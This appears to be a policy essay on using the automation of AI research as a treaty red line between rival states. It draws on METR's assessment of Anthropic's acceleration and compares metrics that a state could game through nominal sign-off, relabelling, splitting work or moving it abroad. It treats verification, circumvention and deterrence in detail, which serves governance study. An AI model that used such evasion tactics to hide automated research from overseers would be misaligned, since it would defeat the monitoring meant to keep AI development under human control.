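A threshold could measure how fast a laboratory's models improve, regardless of how the laboratory works. In 2026 METR tried to measure this at Anthropic, with what it called "unprecedented access to internal data". Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

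The team asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any change was due to AI. It measured progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. It could date unreleased models by when most of Anthropic's staff got access to them. That convention is sensible for a company, but a state could delay the date by restricting a new model to a small research group.

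In METR's main analysis, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The interval reflected uncertainty about each model's score but not other choices in the analysis, which moved the estimate anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

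These numbers came from Anthropic, which had invited the assessors in. Most of the team settled on a doubling, partly because of evidence that Anthropic then redacted. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. If a treaty set its threshold at twice the normal pace, two honest analysts with the same data could disagree about whether it had been crossed.

Attributing the change to AI was harder. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Even so, METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. A laboratory can therefore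 double its pace and still fall well short of a threshold that requires full autonomy.

Anthropic also dropped a planned examination of how it divided its computing between capability and safety work, midway through the assessment and before METR had reached a conclusion. The assessors neither asked for nor received direct access to unreleased models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) quotes METR's judgement that Anthropic's public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration". If a public report can understate acceleration even while the company is opening its files to assessors, a report from a state determined to hide its progress is worth very little as evidence.

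### Why pace is a late signal

AI can speed up researchers a great deal before the pace of progress doubles. Cotra explains this by treating an AI model's capability as dependent on its training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods. In Anthropic's example, each triples in a normal year, so doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain in a year instead of a ninefold one. If training compute still only triples, better methods must provide a 27-fold gain, equal to three normal years of improvement in methods.

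Researchers need chips for experiments as well as time to think. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental computing matter about equally, so with the chips fixed, the speed of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Finding improvements three times as fast would then take nine times the labour. Her range is four to nine times, and she raises her estimate to about ten because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic staff put their average speed-up at about 12 times in informal Slack polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

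The example above implies that if progress runs at *r* times the normal pace, labour must have sped up by a factor of (2*r* − 1)², assuming that AI is the only cause and that ideas are not getting harder to find. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 for *r* then corresponds to labour speed-ups of 1.4 to 23 times. Uncertainty about pace therefore means much greater uncertainty about automation, and a threshold set at twice the normal pace would take effect only after AI had made researchers roughly nine times as productive.

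Outsiders see less than METR did. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that ability had jumped once, with no lasting change in pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A company that withholds its best model loses sales, but a state that wants a lead over its rivals may prefer to keep the model secret anyway, so it gives up almost nothing by hiding the pace of progress.

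### Chips and power

A rival can estimate a large datacentre's power use from satellite pictures of its cooling equipment and electrical substation, and it can also track chip sales and spy on suppliers. None of this needs the other state's help. The first three manoeuvres don't change the result, because a datacentre draws the same power whether someone has signed off on the work, split it among contractors or called it product development.

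A data center draws the same power whether people or AI design its experiments. METR's findings suggest that a rival could learn little from computing alone. Progress at Anthropic roughly doubled for reasons other than faster growth in training computing, so a rival that watched only training computing would have had no warning.

Chips that run agents are also easier to hide than chips used for a training run. Suppose each of the invented programme's 97,000 weekly agent tasks takes one chip-hour. The agents then need about 580 chips, which would draw about 0.8 megawatts with their servers and cooling. That is within the error of almost any estimate of a site with 100,000 chips. If each task took 100 chip-hours, the agents would need nearly 58,000 chips, which the state would struggle to hide. The experiments that the agents launch may need far more computing than the agents themselves, but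 experiments launched by people need it too.

The things that are hardest to hide generally do reveal the least about automation, with an exception for small sites. There seems to be a general reason for this. Bodkin and colleagues quote an AI researcher from a survey by Field, Douglas and Krueger: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion. Buildings and power lines are concrete, but whether people still direct the research depends on how a group of researchers works together, and most of the evidence for it belongs to that group.

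A country's total computing power limits how many AI agents it can run. A country with 1,000 advanced chips can't run 100,000 demanding agents, whatever is in its records. For a small state, that limit might be enough to rule out crossing a threshold. The United States and China both have enough chips that the limit is very loose.

### The metrics compared

The table shows whether each manoeuvre can lower a metric's reading without reducing automation. "Yes" means it can do so easily, and "partly" means only with some sacrifice or to some extent. For chips and pace, a rival makes its own estimate, covering everything the state directs. For the other metrics, the treaty counts declared research by named organisations in one country. The metrics are ordered from the one a rival of a determined state should rely on most to the one it should rely on least.

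| Metric | Nominal sign-off | Splitting the work | Relabelling | Moving abroad | Changing baselines, tests or timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension audits | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Total chips and power | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Pace of progress | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Computing for internal agents | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Capital share of spending | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
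| Headcount | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Researchers' time | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agents' share of tasks or code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Staff surveys | No | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Permission lists and approval records | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

The ranking partly reflects how easy each metric is to falsify, which the table leaves out. Surveys have fewer weak points than the agents' share of tasks, but one instruction to the staff can change every answer, whereas a false task log needs thousands of consistent entries. Headcount is fairly hard to game, but it ranks below agents' computing because it may not fall until automation is nearly complete.

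Comprehension audits rank first because they are difficult for a state to pass, but they can't detect work at an institute that the state never declares. Total chips and power rank second. They are only weakly connected to automation, but they put a rough limit on the size of an undeclared programme, which is more useful than a precise figure that the state can set for itself.

This ranking assumes that the party being measured may cheat. For a company that keeps honest records, surveys about major decisions and the compute used by internal agents would move near the top, and total chips would fall near the bottom. Rules written for companies may therefore be a poor model for a treaty between rivals, even if they work well domestically.

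### What a combination adds

The best reason to use several metrics is that a manoeuvre which lowers one usually leaves another unchanged. Padding lowers the agents' share of tasks but adds to the payroll. Relabelling moves computing into a product category, which should then show more customers. A state that used all five manoeuvres on the invented programme could report few automated tasks and thorough approvals, but its models would still improve unusually fast for its number of chips.

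Combining metrics can also deter cheating. In the earlier example, free gaming stops being worthwhile when the chance of exposure reaches one in three. Suppose falsifying any one metric carries a 15% chance of exposure. If the state must falsify three, and the chances are independent, the chance of being exposed at least once is 1 − 0.85³, or about 39%, so gaming is no longer worthwhile. The chances may not be independent, since one ministry could write all three sets of records and check them against each other. The combination should therefore include at least one figure that the ministry doesn't produce, such as an outside estimate of electrical power.

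The pace of model improvement and the amount of computing work well together as metrics. If a laboratory's models improve faster than the growth of its chips can explain, something else has changed. METR used this reasoning at Anthropic when it ruled out training compute as the cause and then looked for others. A rival could make a rougher comparison from outside, using the other state's public models and an estimate of its chips, but this would fail if that state kept its best models secret.

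Unexplained progress can also have innocent causes. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI ability, apparently linked to the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People made that advance when AI did far less of the research than it does now. A rival that treated all unexplained progress as automation would have raised a false alarm, so a suspicious combination of readings is a good reason to demand an audit but not enough to justify sabotage.

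## How precisely to draw the line against evasion

If rivals set the line at 95% automation, the managers of the invented programme can calculate that 2,001 signatures a week will keep them under it. A vaguer warning that rivals won't tolerate "largely automated" research would prevent that calculation, but it would also leave an honest laboratory unable to tell whether it is in danger. Strategists disagree about which problem is worse.

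### The case for a vague line

In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja answered critics who said MAIM lacked usable red lines. They describe deterrence as shaping a rival's expectations, which precise lines, deliberate ambiguity and continuing talks can all do. Their main example is cyberwar. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals have never specified how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has taken down the power grid.

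But rivals can probe a vague line too. In February 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had got into the networks of energy and water companies, apparently so that they could disrupt them in a crisis. The hackers had done no damage, so it was hard to say that they had crossed a line.

Hendrycks and Khoja also compare red lines with law, where words like "reasonable" constrain people without a precise definition. They call tax law an exception that avoids such words and is "particularly fragile" as a result. They don't want a line to be arbitrarily vague, and reject "AGI" as a threshold because a rival would learn nothing from it. Governments would start with an ambiguous line and clarify it in detailed talks. If the talks failed, an early, mild act of sabotage would show the other side that it had gone too far.

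Talks can take years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty gave the United States and the Soviet Union a standing commission to discuss compliance, but their dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar lasted six years.

### What the critics fear

Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence works partly because a nuclear attack is unmistakable. There is no equally clear moment when superintelligence arrives. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that the danger lies in the gap between two countries' abilities, so fully automated research is only a proxy for it.

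Abecassis set out his objections in *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence. He thinks a recursion could outrun any response, and that acceptable agents, which write ordinary software, are very close to dangerous ones. A state could move from one to the other by "salami slicing", taking steps too small to justify a reaction. He also finds MAIM circular, because states are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, but they can't credibly threaten sabotage over a line that they need inspections to see. He would draw the line much earlier, at chip manufacturing or the concentration of computing in datacentres.

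Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, worried more about attacks by mistake. They wrote *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* within days of the MAIM proposal, and Mazarr restates its argument in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is "no obvious threshold" for an attack. The result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

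A simple calculation shows why the threshold for attack would be so low. Suppose a state would lose *D* by failing to stop a real recursion and *H* by attacking an innocent programme. If it must choose now, it does better on average by attacking when the probability of a real recursion exceeds *H* / (*H* + *D*). That probability is 10% if *D* is nine times *H*, and 1% if *D* is 99 times *H*. Governments that accept MAIM's premise, that a rival's success could end their independence, would put *D* very high and might attack on thin evidence however carefully the line was worded. The calculation changes if they can wait for better evidence, which depends largely on whether a recursion takes days, as Abecassis fears, or months, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect.

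*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) gives examples of a false alarm and a missed advance. American officials might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and take it for a bid for superintelligence. They might also miss a new model architecture. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025 with a strong model that needed relatively little computing. Arnold, a political scientist, expects states to spread false information that understates their progress, since this would be a rational way to avoid sabotage. He wants rivals to track more indicators and to establish "clear thresholds for action".

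Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from racing towards superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. That is partly fair, since governments would spy on each other's laboratories and fear them anyway. But a government that has publicly threatened sabotage is under more pressure to act on an ambiguous report than one that has made no such threat.

### What AI researchers think of red lines

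Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found them divided over red lines for autonomous research. A forecasting researcher at a nonprofit said that a red line becomes more "decoupled" from the risk as it becomes more concrete, and called this "an inherent struggle". In the invented programme, for example, "95% of tasks" is concrete, but the danger is research that speeds itself up, which could begin at 90% or fail to begin at 99%.

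Other participants worried about timing. One feared that a line drawn too early would handicap useful work and a line drawn too late would be useless. Another expected AI to reach some fixed threshold without much happening, which would make the threshold look "pretty silly". Five clearly preferred transparency to rigid limits, and one of them asked for "mandatory reporting and monitoring". Reporting helps with companies, but a determined state would control what it reported. The interviews are a rough guide to opinion, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and they spoke before agents did most of the programming at leading companies.

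A precise definition doesn't guarantee a precise measurement. Anthropic's 2025 policy defined dramatic acceleration as two average years of progress in one year, which it equated with roughly a thousandfold increase in effective training compute. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls this threshold "quite precisely defined" but objects that Anthropic did not indicate how it would measure the acceleration.

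### A lower threshold

Treaty negotiators can leave a margin for error by setting the threshold well below the level they fear. If they fear 95% automation and set the limit at 80%, a programme at 97% would have to hide 17 percentage points of automation instead of 2.

| Manoeuvre | Needed to get below 95% | Needed to get below 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Sign agent tasks without reading them | 2,001 signatures a week | 17,001 signatures a week |
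| Move agent tasks outside the boundary | just over 40,000 tasks | just over 85,000 tasks |
| Add human tasks of two hours each | about 105 staff | about 1,060 staff |

The margin makes padding take more work, but at two minutes a signature, 19 approvers working 30 hours a week could still supply the 17,001 signatures. A margin therefore does little good unless the treaty also excludes nominal sign-off from the count.

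The margin is also meant to give rivals time to respond. At OpenAI, the ratio of agents' working hours to people's at least tripled in about two and a half months in the summer of 2026. If the invented programme's agent tasks grew that fast while people kept doing 3,000, agents' share of tasks would rise from 80% to 95% in about three and a half months. The rise from 90% to 95% would take about seven weeks, which is hardly enough time to arrange an inspection, argue over the findings and agree on a response.

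### Several metrics, any one of which is enough

A treaty could limit several metrics and treat a programme as over the line if it exceeds any one limit. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a "simple and transparent" threshold that could serve as one of these limits. It is based on how much the rate of AI progress has increased, in line with the companies' own thresholds.

Suppose the treaty limits the agents' share of tasks to 95%, each organisation's agent tasks to 40,000 a week, and the pace of progress to twice normal. The invented programme can easily get under the first limit with 2,001 signatures and under the second by splitting into three organisations. The limit on pace is harder to escape, since neither signatures nor contractors affect it. Extra metrics are worth adding only if they are hard to game, so the ranking of metrics matters more than their number.

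Each added metric also creates another way to wrongly accuse an honest programme. Suppose there are five metrics, each with a 10% chance a year of flagging an honest programme and a 40% chance of flagging a dishonest one. If the chances are independent and one flag is enough, inspectors would catch 92% of dishonest programmes a year but wrongly flag 41% of honest ones. If they required two flags, they would catch 66% and wrongly flag 8%. A treaty could sensibly allow inspectors to ask questions after one flag and conduct an audit after two.

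### An anti-circumvention rule from tax law

Tax authorities have long dealt with people who follow the words of a rule but defeat its purpose. In 1928 an American, Evelyn Gregory, wanted to take shares out of a company she owned without paying tax on a dividend. She set up a second company, moved the shares into it and dissolved it six days after creating it, then claimed the lower tax that applied to corporate reorganisations. Although she had followed the statute to the letter, the Supreme Court ruled against her in 1935 because the new company had no business purpose.

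Congress wrote the principle into tax law in 2010. Where it applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from the tax saved, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving tax. Britain's 2013 rule covers arrangements that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". China's corporate tax law lets officials adjust arrangements that lack a reasonable commercial purpose.

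Hendrycks and Khoja are wrong that tax law does without vague words, but the history supports their broader view that precise rules need vaguer rules to back them up. The United States and China, whose agreement would matter most, already apply a rule of this kind at home.

An equivalent treaty clause might tell inspectors to disregard any arrangement that lowers a programme's reading without materially changing how it does research, if lowering the reading was a main purpose. Inspectors at the invented programme could ask what would happen if the agents no longer needed signatures from the 100 approvers. If the agents would produce the same research at the same speed, the signatures don't count and the reading goes back to 97%. Inspectors could ask the same about the eight contractors or the datacentre abroad. The purpose condition protects a laboratory that reviews lightly because its agents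 are reliable, or that hired contractors to save money.

The clause helps only with facts that inspectors already have, so it wouldn't reveal a secret institute or a false log. It also needs someone to apply it. Britain's tax authority must put a case to an independent panel before using the rule and must prove abuse if the taxpayer goes to court, but rival states have no court that both would obey. If the accusing state applied the clause itself, it could call almost any arrangement evasion.

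Disclosure could reduce disputes. In the United States, the penalty for a transaction without economic substance is 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer didn't disclose the relevant facts. A treaty could similarly presume good faith for contractors and foreign sites that a state declared in advance, and bad faith for any undeclared ones that a rival discovered.

### Who has to prove what

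Inspectors will seldom be able to prove that human approval is nominal. The treaty could instead presume that any programme above a certain number of chips is over the line until the state shows that people direct it. The invented programme's managers would then gain nothing from empty approval records, because they would have to present researchers who could explain the work.

But an honest state may be unable to prove its innocence. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and account for them. Iraq secretly destroyed most of its stocks that year but kept inadequate records, so it could not prove they were gone. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded, citing the weapons as a reason. American investigators later found no stockpiles.

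The problem grows with the number of programmes. Suppose 20 are large enough that they must prove their innocence, and only one is cheating. If a tenth of the 19 honest ones fail to do so, perhaps because they won't show their secrets to a rival's experts, about two honest programmes will fail along with the cheat. Failing to prove innocence would therefore be a good reason to keep questioning a programme, but not to attack it.

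### Graded responses

If a state faces sabotage at 95% automation and nothing at 94.9%, its managers will spend heavily to shave off the last two points that would put them over the threshold. Chinese firms responded similarly to a tax rate that dropped suddenly at a fixed level of research spending. Smaller consequences that start at lower levels of automation would weaken this incentive.

For example, a treaty could require monthly data once automation passes 80%, comprehension audits once it passes 90%, and a cut in chip sales and cloud access once it passes 95%. States would reserve sabotage for a programme that refused audits while other evidence pointed to fast, self-directed progress. With its 2,001 signatures, the invented programme would avoid only the loss of chips and cloud access, and its researchers would still face the auditors. Mistakes would also do less harm, because a laboratory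 can recover from an unnecessary audit.

Hendrycks and Khoja likewise want escalating steps that communicate growing discomfort. Abecassis doubts that the lower steps would stop anyone. In tabletop exercises about AI races, he saw the United States and China routinely sabotage each other's projects in secret, which slowed both sides but did not stop them. A determined state might accept mild penalties and carry on.

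Publishing every step would also help a rival prepare. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends signalling red lines clearly while keeping response options and intelligence sources undisclosed. This suggests announcing the thresholds and the mild responses but leaving the severe ones, such as cutting a cable, vague. Ambiguity about severe responses is less harmful because an honest laboratory needs to know where the line is more than how a rival might respond to a violation.

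### Limiting computing and research directly

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues limits the computation used in training instead of measuring automation. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds a ban on post-training, the further training of a finished model, above 10²³. These limits are low. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations.

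The limit of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored sites fits these numbers. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ low-precision calculations a second, so they would take a week to reach 10²² and two years to reach 10²⁴. But Scher and colleagues note that the computing needed for a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year. After two more years at that rate, the same 16 chips could match in about 80 days what a 10²⁴-calculation run achieves today.

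For that reason they would also ban some research. Article VIII of a related draft treaty, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists the forbidden subjects, including better methods for creating frontier models, decentralised training and advances in making AI chips. The ban applies to these subjects whoever does the work, so adding signatures or human tasks would not help the invented programme avoid it.

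Relabelling research would still be a way around the ban, because someone must decide whether a faster data loader improves "the efficiency of AI development". *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) studies how to check such bans but "remains agnostic" about where their boundaries should lie. Under *Article IX* of the website's draft, each country's own agency would penalise forbidden research. That would work better if the government wants to stop its scientists than if it employs them to cheat.

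Scher and colleagues hope to verify the research ban partly by interviewing researchers, since perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. A programme whose agents do 97% of the tasks has far fewer people to interview. They also concede that once AI can substantially automate its own development, governments must control how models are run as well as how they are trained, which would be more invasive. Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026, so that point may be close. Their limits are harder to game than an automation threshold, but they require a halt to frontier development, and Scher and colleagues admit that governments don't yet have the will for one.

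### False alarms and pretexts

Broad wording would already catch ordinary laboratories. OpenAI's agents supplied about 76% of the combined working hours in its research organisation by mid-August, so the company would have exceeded a 75% limit on their share of hours. A rule against research in which AI "collaborates" would cover more than 90% of Anthropic's work, although none of that work was fully autonomous. A rival could cite either company's own published figures against it.

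Normal business practices would also draw accusations of evasion, because laboratories hire contractors, rent chips abroad, revise their thresholds and approve routine changes without reading them closely. Some strategists advise governments to take steps that would look like evasion. As an alternative to MAIM, Mazarr suggests that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects and make themselves harder to hurt, partly by "hiding, concealing and dispersing" AI infrastructure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience. A state that followed this advice could spread its agents over a dozen unmarked sites purely for protection, and a rival counting agents would see a programme that had split up and hidden.

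Governments have also failed to act when they had good grounds. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Mowshowitz points out that North Korea built nuclear weapons after correctly betting that nobody would go far enough to stop it. He calls superintelligence much "murkier" to define than a bomb, which makes it easier for governments to justify either waiting or striking.

### What proof of deliberate gaming adds

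Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a state is gaming the threshold. The rival then learns that the state's approvers spend two minutes on each task. If it would expect to see this in 90% of states that are gaming and 60% of those that aren't, its estimate rises only to 27%. Suppose it instead obtains a ministry order telling approvers to sign everything so that the programme stays below 95%. If its spies would find such an order in 30% of gaming states, and something that looked like one in 0.5% of honest states, its estimate rises to 94%.

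The order would also meet the second half of the anti-circumvention clause, which concerns purpose and is usually harder to prove than the first. It would cast doubt on the state's other records, since a ministry that ordered empty approvals could also have ordered false logs, and it would make the response easier to defend to allies. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a rival which hardens its projects and dismisses demands for transparency gives others "ample confirmation" of its intentions. A written order to deceive would be stronger evidence, because a state might harden its datacentres simply out of fear.

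Even so, the order wouldn't show how much of its research the programme had automated. A government might cheat at 96% automation because it expected rivals to overreact, or at 99.9% because its AI agents could do the research without people. Rivals could fairly respond to the order by demanding audits and cutting off the government's chip supply. To justify sabotage, they would also need evidence of the automation itself.

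The accuser must also persuade others without exposing its spies. In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell showed the UN Security Council satellite pictures and played intercepted conversations as proof that Iraq was hiding weapons. Much of what he told them was wrong, so a government shown a leaked order about AI approvals would have good reason to ask where it came from.
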